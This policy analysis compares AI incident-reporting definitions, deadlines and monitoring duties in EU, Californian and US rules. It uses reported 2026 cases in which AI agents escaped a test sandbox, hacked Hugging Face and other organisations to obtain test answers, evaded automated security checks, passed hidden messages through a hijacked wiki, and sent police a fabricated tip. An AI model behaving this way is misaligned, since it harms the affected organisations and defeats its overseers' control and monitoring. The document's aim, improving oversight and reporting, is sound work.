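Incident reporting appears on almost every list of rules that do not depend on how AI systems are built, because a duty to tell the government when something goes wrong seems to require no theory of how AI works. The law must still define which events to report. Some definitions require harm, such as a death or a long power cut. Others cover anything an AI system does that its operators had not allowed, whether or not anyone is harmed. The difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because if only a catastrophe triggers the duty, the government receives no reports until one has happened.

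### The European Union's definition

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. None of these results depends on how developers trained the system. DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to know when they have to report.

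Two groups have to use this definition. Article 73 of the act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days in the most serious cases, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies. Article 55 covers the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must report "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal. The EU has postponed some duties for high-risk systems but kept its timetable for general-purpose models, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer.

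The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more precise. It gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The act's own list of results that make an incident serious does not include cybersecurity breaches. Commission guidance counts them as serious incidents but is not binding, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out.

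The code also mentions near misses, which the act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found them in three of the code's measures. After a near miss, a company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but it does not have to tell the Commission about the near miss.

The definition does not depend on how an AI system is built, but the guidance for applying it assumes a particular architecture. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft assumes a single AI system, a single failure and a single chain of cause and effect. The act's word "indirectly" is broad enough to cover harm that several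 companies' agents cause together, but a provider following the guidance might overlook such harm.

### California's definition

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
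- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. (This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.)

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that the first three require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to an injury or worse, even though nobody could recover the copies. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they have harmed nobody.

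A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. On the state's reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours. Both laws use essentially the same definition of an incident, so officials in those states will get the same few reports sooner.

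### The US government's definition

The broadest definition has no legal force. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, published in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices* defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set, either on the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it "may or may not affect an external party". A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

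This definition is based on behaviour and covers much more than hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. But the definition leaves out misuse. If a criminal hijacks an agent and directs it to attack a hospital, the agencies do not count the attack as a control incident, because they treat it as instructed. The EU would count the same attack as an incident if a patient died.

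The agencies describe agents as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools. This is today's design, but the word "typically" leaves room for others. An agent must be able to take in information from its surroundings and act on its own towards a goal, which a robot trained entirely in a simulated world would also do. California's phrase about models "trained on a broad data set" doesn't allow for exceptions in the same way.

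| Definition | What triggers it | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 in the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed | 5 days for a breach; 15 for serious harm |
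| California SB 53 | Harm, or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| US agencies' guidance | Uninstructed behaviour that breaks an operator's limits | Nobody is obliged to | No legal deadline |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. Without instructions from any human, the models left the test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. They obtained some private data, passwords and access keys, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

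*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a timeline. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know what the earlier observations meant, and testing resumed after some repairs. Within the following week, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

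This was plainly a control incident under the definition the US agencies wrote three months later. What the team saw in May was at least a near-miss and probably a control incident too, because agents had already broken limits set by their operator and the definition does not require an outside victim.

California's definition is much harder to apply. Nobody died or was injured, so only the category on deception could cover the event. Arnold and Llerena found every part of that category uncertain. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every means they had to finish the task. The exception for tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The link to catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, since stealing test answers is far removed from causing fifty deaths or a billion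 dollars of damage. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also concluded that the event probably fell below the thresholds in all three states.

Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, and later evidence makes it easier to argue that the agents used deception. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Even so, Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the states' definition.

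Arnold and Llerena's objection to the definition seems right insofar as a developer often cannot know whether an event involved deception or showed a higher risk until somebody has investigated it, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. They would instead require a report when an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of safety or security. None of these criteria depends on a particular architecture either.

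### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to do so. Fischer and Presta think the act's definition arguably did not cover the event, since it caused no death, infrastructure failure or serious harm to property. The better argument for a duty to report is that the incident was a cybersecurity breach, which both the Commission's guidance and the code that OpenAI signed treat as reportable.

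In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the website Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that EU law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The law would miss a case in which the same agents left the test environment and spent a month on the open internet without breaking into anything. Their developer would have lost control of them just as completely, but there would have been no breach to report and no harm.

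Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that even the actual event probably falls outside the reporting duty. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and Article 55 applies to the makers of models already on it. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

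One reply is that the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how it applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. Another is that the internal model did not act alone. OpenAI's account says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the internal-only models, copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. These replies make a duty to report plausible in this case, but they would be little use if an unreleased model had acted alone and affected only its developer's own computers.

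The AI Office did not settle the matter by accepting the report. It found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

The dependence on release also assumes a certain architecture. It suits models that a company trains, finishes and then sells, because most of the people a model could hurt encounter it only after it goes on sale. It suits a continually learning system much less well, because a company could use one internally for years to do research and manage computers without ever having a finished product to sell.

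### Events that harm nobody

OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. Nothing was missing and nobody could identify any damage, but OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. Hennis thinks the law may not have required one. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

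OpenAI did not do the same every time. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had sent no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI also waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Because the definition of a reportable incident is so unclear, the company ends up deciding what to tell officials and when.

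The definitions differ widely on smaller events. In one case, an Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a live government website. An unfinished form injures nobody and damages no property, so the EU definition would probably not cover it unless the filing infringed somebody's fundamental rights. California's law would cover it only if the model had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. The US agencies would count it if nobody had told the model to use the real site and the action was significant, because they list unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. Officials could learn from such a case, because an agent that wrongly submits a real form might, with different tools, submit a real payment or order for chemicals.

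Counting behaviour as an incident could produce too many reports. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at the leading companies. An office that received a separate report for each one would struggle to find the few that mattered. The US agencies recommend that companies score incidents and near-misses by severity, and Arnold and Llerena suggest combining less urgent events into periodic reports. Either approach would let lawmakers keep a broad definition and reserve the short deadlines for the worst cases. Officials may still be unable to use the information to prevent harm.

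### When the clock starts

Most of these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, which can be long after it happened. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, shortly after OpenAI's announcement. Without that review, a 15-day deadline would never have started.

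The Hugging Face timeline has the same problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the incident became public. If the team's observations in May had been reportable and had counted as discovery by the company, the report would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Victims are a second source of reports, and the laws that apply to them depend so little on AI that they would survive almost any change in architecture. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, and HSF Kramer points out that this duty is the same whether the attacker is a person or an agent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that US public companies must disclose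 a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that all 50 states have data breach laws. But victims can report only what they notice, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

### A model that nobody is watching

In every case so far, a large company ran the models and kept records that somebody could search afterwards. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no such records. Matias and Zhang (2026) raise this problem in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab in response to New York's new law.

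Suppose an accounting firm downloads such a model and runs it on its own server as an agent that chases unpaid invoices. The agent gets into a customer's payment system without permission and changes some records. If the model's developer never finds out, it cannot report the incident. Even if it does find out, SB 53 does not require a report if the model is below California's computing threshold.

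California's deception category would not cover this case even if the model were above the threshold. It requires the model to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. On the accounting firm's server, the developer has no monitoring and may have no working controls, so there may be nothing for the model to get around. This category is the only part of California's definition that can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it assumes that the developer is still supervising the model. The EU's Article 55 also puts the reporting duty on the developer, and Article 73 would probably not apply because software for chasing invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

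The US agencies' definition fits the case best. It refers to limits set by the operator, here the accounting firm, and the agencies say their practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. But a small firm has little reason to follow voluntary advice that would mean admitting the incident to its own customer.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that the public can also use California's online reporting portal, which could help if the customer noticed the changed records. However, the form asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the customer would be unlikely to know which model was involved, let alone how much computing power its developer had used. Even Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, could not identify the model that attacked it. State officials must review developers' reports, but the law only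 says they "may" review the public's.

Matias and Zhang recommend extending the reporting duty beyond developers to the whole supply chain. They would also judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has, instead of by the computing power used in training. This is closer to an architecture-agnostic rule than anything in the state laws, and it would cover the accounting firm. It would be harder to administer, because thousands of businesses would need to know that they had a duty, and officials would have to decide whether it also applied to a hobbyist with an agent on a laptop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

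Supply-chain reporting also relies on an operator who is willing to report. Matias and Zhang note that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Someone who released such a worm on purpose would not report it, so the first reports would have to come from the victims. A hospital whose computers had stopped working might have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

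## Whether incident reports give early warning

Officials can use incident reports to record harm or to predict it. A record helps victims claim compensation and engineers repair faults, even if every report comes too late to prevent the harm it describes. Prediction is harder, but reporting can defend against irreversible harm only by predicting it. Some events with the same cause must happen before the harm, and somebody must notice them, report them and see the pattern in time.

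### From hazard to accident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how an incident develops in stages. A hazard, which is a dangerous condition in a system, becomes a "situation" when the system is exposed to the outside world. The incident that follows is either a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, or a harm event.

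Suppose a hospital ward starts using an AI agent that orders medicines but sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. One night it orders a thousand times the right dose, and a pharmacist spots the mistake. If the pharmacist had been on a break, the same fault might have killed the patient. Reporting the near miss could therefore prevent a death without any patient having to be harmed first.

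A near miss in aviation could have given early warning of a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the ground at the same place on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

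### Where the near-miss ratios come from

Safety managers often claim that near misses far outnumber harms, and the figures they quote come mostly from factories. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and one causes a serious one. He drew on insurance claims and company records, which later researchers have been unable to find. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies. For each serious injury he counted roughly 10 minor injuries and 30 cases of property damage. He also added a figure of 600 near misses, which is much less reliable because it came from separate interviews in which workers recalled their close calls.

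Even a correct ratio would show only how often each kind of event happens, not that small and large events have the same causes. A factory could halve its hand injuries by handing out gloves without becoming any less likely to explode. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from this kind of disaster. The equipment involved had released flammable vapour several times in the previous ten years, and those releases were a better warning than the injury rates.

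AI has had some early warnings of the right kind. After its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic looked for common causes. It found that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they would do harm to finish a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviours in the documents it publishes with its models. A close reader of those documents could have expected something worse, but probably could not have predicted when or where.

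Other catastrophes may have hardly any reportable near misses. A group that used an AI system to design a biological weapon would hide its failed attempts, and the first event that outsiders noticed might be the outbreak. Even many reports of invoicing agents exceeding their permissions would reveal little about that group. The ratio for AI therefore depends on the type of catastrophe, and could be high for agents that act without permission and close to zero for deliberate misuse.

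### What nine industries do with reports

Wei and Heim studied how the United States collects incident reports in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the reporting systems by purpose, who sends and receives the reports, which events count, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made.

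Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies responsible. The two aims need opposite designs, because an engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a candid account. They suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems, such as a voluntary one where companies share what went wrong and another where citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

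They also found that reports need to come from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and airport staff. Pesticide manufacturers rarely see the people who fall ill, so the authorities get their information through farm workers, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals. AI developers are in a similar position when people run models on their own machines. Independent databases of AI incidents already exist, but most of the top contributors to the best-known one come from civil society, and the entries often lack details an engineer would need.

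The study is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about how much such a system improves safety. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting, so they could not compare these with similar industries that had none. Most of these industries also see the same kinds of events repeatedly. Pilots have landed aircraft hundreds of millions of times, but no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control.

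Aviation's confidential reporting system encourages people to report their own mistakes by limiting their risk of punishment. After the TWA crash, the FAA asked pilots to report hazards directly to it, but many did not trust the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not if the event was a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

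The share of events that people report varies widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. In medicine the share is far lower. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' own systems captured only 14% of the harm that older patients suffered in hospital. Staff had not seen most of the missing events as something to report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that typically 94% of side effects from medicines went unreported.

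Most AI warning signs are hard to report for reasons similar to those for drug side effects. A side effect can look like the illness itself, and the person who should report it may be the doctor who prescribed the drug. Finding an AI warning sign can mean searching through thousands of ordinary-looking records, and the company that searches is the one that would be embarrassed. Bird strikes are easier to report because the bird leaves a dent in the aircraft and nobody blames the pilot.

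### How long a pattern takes to appear

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose warnings of a certain kind occur λ times a year, people report a share r of them, and officials need k reports to recognise a pattern. Reports then arrive λr times a year, or one every 1/(λr) years on average, so the expected wait for the pattern is k/(λr) years.

With one warning a month (λ = 12) and three reports needed (k = 3), the expected wait is 2.5 years if people report a tenth of the warnings and six months if they report half. The table also includes the rates from medicine and aviation. Its last column assumes that warnings arrive randomly and independently.

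| Share reported | Comparable case | Expected wait | Chance of three reports within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Side effects of medicines | 4.2 years | 4% |
| 10% | | 2.5 years | 12% |
| 14% | Harm in US hospitals | 1.8 years | 24% |
| 50% | | 6 months | 94% |
| 91% | Wildlife hitting aircraft | 3.3 months | Over 99% |

Where the reports go also matters. If five governments each receive a fifth of them and do not share them, each will wait five times as long to receive the same number, so six months becomes two and a half years. Something similar happened to United's warning, which stayed inside one airline.

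Whether the pattern will appear before the disaster depends on the near-miss ratio, so it can't be judged from the wait alone. If there are M warnings for every accident and a fraction r of them are reported, the odds are rM to 1 that the next event officials learn of is a warning rather than the accident. Officials need k reported warnings before the accident, and the chance of that is (rM/(rM + 1)) to the power k.

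Heinrich's ratio is 300 harmless events for each serious one. At that ratio, if officials needed three reports to see a pattern and people reported only a tenth of the warnings, officials would still have a 91% chance of seeing it before the first accident. With 10 warnings for each accident, the chance would fall to about 13%. If people reported half of the warnings, it would rise to 58%, which is a big improvement but hardly reassuring if the accident is irreversible. The chance does not depend on the number of warnings per year, because if AI use doubles and everything else stays the same, warnings and accidents both come twice as fast.

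The model is optimistic in assuming that officials recognise the pattern as soon as the third report arrives. They would also need to know which reports are related and whether the behaviour tends to lead to harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a large body of reports can also show which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress towards harm. Without that knowledge, officials would either investigate every cluster of three reports or ignore them all.

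But k does not have to be three. One near miss can be enough if somebody investigates it thoroughly, as the United crew's could have been. Spending money on investigators may therefore shorten the wait as much as spending it on collecting more reports.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company was running an automated test of the model on web tasks, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system flagged the message as spam and nobody investigated it.

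Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and the public two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". But about ten weeks of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic detected the tip, so a law that gave companies 15 days from discovery to report would have changed very little.

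Such a delay can allow an incident to be repeated. Another Anthropic test model submitted one visa application on a live government website in May and 19 more in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. If somebody had noticed the first application when it was submitted, the company would have had more than two months to prevent the other 19.

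Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as having minimal real-world impact and being much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. That is fair, but the break-ins also took a long time to find. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI companies often disclosed such events weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

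In the waiting-time model, detection delay adds to the wait. If every report arrived 81 days late, a six-month wait would become nearly nine months, while a wait of two and a half years would grow by less than a tenth. Events that nobody detects lengthen the wait more, because they reduce r, the share reported. That share equals the share detected multiplied by the share of detected events that are reported. If a company notices a fifth of its warnings and reports half of those, r is 0.1. A perfectly enforced duty to report would raise r only to 0.2, and the expected wait would still be 15 months unless the company also detected more of its warnings.

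Anthropic responded to what it found by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The near miss led to precautions, as it should, at least inside one company.

### Candour and punishment

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, covering what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, would help people trying to prevent the next incident but would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Company lawyers are therefore likely to keep reports short and vague, which California's brief reporting form allows.

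GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, made seven recommendations in September 2026 in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Each of them bears on a different part of the waiting-time problem:

- Companies would have to report near misses, and also incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would bring in many more of the events that come before harm. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.
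- Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to identify which agent did what. This would help people to detect warnings that they now miss.
- Independent investigators would examine the most serious incidents and near misses, so that officials could learn more from each report.
- Governments would try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
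- Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, officials would check that they had done so, and other companies would hear about the lessons.

The proposal to make near-miss reports compulsory is the most contentious. In aviation, US airlines must report accidents and a list of serious incidents, but pilots and other workers report most lesser events voluntarily, for good reason. An accident has victims and wreckage, so a regulator can usually find out that somebody failed to report it. The only evidence of a near miss may be in a company's own records, and deciding that it was a near miss takes judgement. If the law punishes a company for failing to report what it has noticed, the company has an incentive not to look too closely.

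When reporting is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will report the least. A company that does report may also look worse than its rivals. Anthropic's disclosures brought headlines and a rebuke from the police in October, while a competitor that never searched its records would have avoided both. A legal duty to report removes some of that disadvantage because it applies to every company.

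A mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems better than either alone. The law could require reports of a short list of near misses that are hard to dispute, such as an agent reaching a live outside system during a test that was meant to be closed. For everything else, companies and their staff could report voluntarily to a body that has no power to fine them, as pilots report to NASA. In the EU, the AI Office currently both receives the reports and enforces the rules. Its investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face report may well have been justified, but it may also make other companies less willing to report.

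In October 2026 the White House's task force on AI said that companies must report and remedy incidents, but Aydogan writes that its statement named no penalties for those that do not. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

In November the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A White House memo followed on 7 December. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, instead describes the 12 months as the time agencies have to encourage such reports and propose ways to reduce the legal risk of making them. Companies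 would still have to fix the weaknesses.

These plans seem to be aimed mainly at the victims of AI-driven attacks, not at the companies that build the models. When the task force met on 12 November, it discussed legal relief for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. The Express Tribune reported that national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents were a separate item. Protecting victims is still worthwhile, because a power company that reports an intrusion early may reveal an agent whose developer has noticed nothing. But the protection would do little for an engineer at an AI company who has found something worrying in test records and wonders what will happen if the company reports it.

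Legal protection that goes too far could also let a careless company report a disaster and escape the consequences, while the people it harmed bore the losses. Aviation limits this risk by excluding crimes and accidents from protection. An AI safe harbour could similarly cover near misses and leave victims free to sue over actual harm.

### When the architecture changes

Patterns that officials learned from one architecture might not hold for the next. For example, Anthropic found that its models disregarded evidence about their surroundings, but an agent that learned entirely in a simulated world might not do the same.

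Aviation had a similar experience when jets arrived. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board. Repeatedly pressurising the cabin for high-altitude flight had weakened the metal. Decades of reports about propeller aircraft had not prepared anyone for metal fatigue that could destroy a nearly new airliner. But much of what people had learned about weather, navigation and tired crews still applied to jets, because it did not depend on the engine or the cabin.

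AI incident reports that record which safeguard failed, what the system could reach and who noticed will probably stay useful for longer than reports about the quirks of a particular model. A report that a "closed" test was connected to the internet, or that a hospital had no way to switch an agent off, would be useful whatever kind of agent was involved.

A new architecture would also lengthen the wait before officials could identify a new pattern in the reports. At first only a few systems would be in use, so warnings would be rarer. Staff would be less likely to recognise one, and officials would need more reports to be sure they were seeing the same fault. Suppose warnings fell from twelve a year to four, the share reported fell from a half to a quarter, and the number of reports needed rose from three to four. The expected wait would go from six months to four years. If the new architecture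 spread quickly, warnings would soon become more frequent, but by then many more people would be exposed to its faults.

Who sends the reports may matter even more. Matias and Zhang write that developers had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments. If a new design spread this way, hospitals, banks and ordinary users would see the first warnings, rather than the few large companies that now send most of the reports.

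## Monitoring AI systems after release

Post-market monitoring is a provider's duty to look for evidence about its product after release and to act on what it finds. Unlike an incident report, which begins with an event that somebody noticed, monitoring is required even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. The EU AI Act defines it as everything a provider does to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" so that it can tell when it must correct or prevent a problem. The definition appears in *Chapter IX* of the annotated copy of the act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

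Some failures can be found only by counting them across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues compared its warnings with the records of nearly 28,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would not have seen a single miss as an incident, because doctors also miss sepsis when they work without a computer.

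Monitoring can help people detect a larger share of warnings. The company in the earlier example noticed a fifth of its warnings and reported all of those. If it had noticed half, the wait for a pattern would have fallen from 15 months to six.

### What the EU asks of high-risk systems

Article 72 of the act applies to providers of high-risk systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, and related parts of the act set out these steps:

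1. The provider writes a monitoring plan and includes it in the system's technical documentation.
2. It "actively and systematically" collects data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources.
3. It analyses the data to judge whether the system still meets the act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it also studies how the system interacts with other AI systems.
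4. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

Providers can match their monitoring effort to the risk. This article gives them no right to sensitive operational data from police forces, so they may know least about some of the systems whose mistakes are hardest for outsiders to see.

Hardly any of this depends on architecture. The act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, so it would cover a recruitment program whether the program was a language model or a kind of system nobody has invented yet. But its list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and the safety parts of products, limits what Article 72 can do about catastrophic risk. A general-purpose agent that could break into computer networks would fall under the article only if its provider intended it for one of the listed uses.

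Providers do not have to do any of this yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main requirements for systems like recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's deadline for publishing a template for the monitoring plan moved from February 2026 to 2 September 2027, which could leave providers only three months to use it before the requirements apply.

### What the EU asks of the most powerful models

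Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, releasing or using such a model (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). It has no separate clause on post-market monitoring.

Under the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies that sign agree to gather information about what a released model can do, how it tends to behave, what it can access and what effects it has. The code's suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, paying people who find faults, searching known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model, and keeping logs in a form that protects privacy. A company that also sells products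 containing its model must monitor the model in those products.

The company must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it has released, to the model's written reasoning if there is any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can skip this step if it shows the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

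If monitoring suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must add safeguards and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model before going any further. It also sends the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

The code could give the AI Office some early warning of a paradigm shift. Companies must tell the office about developments that materially change the risks, and the code gives the example of a new architecture that makes AI much more capable or efficient. This only helps if the new design comes from a company that signed the code and somebody at the office understands what the report means. The experts who led the drafting warned in July 2025 that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, and asked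 for a unit to do so.

### The AI Office's first questions

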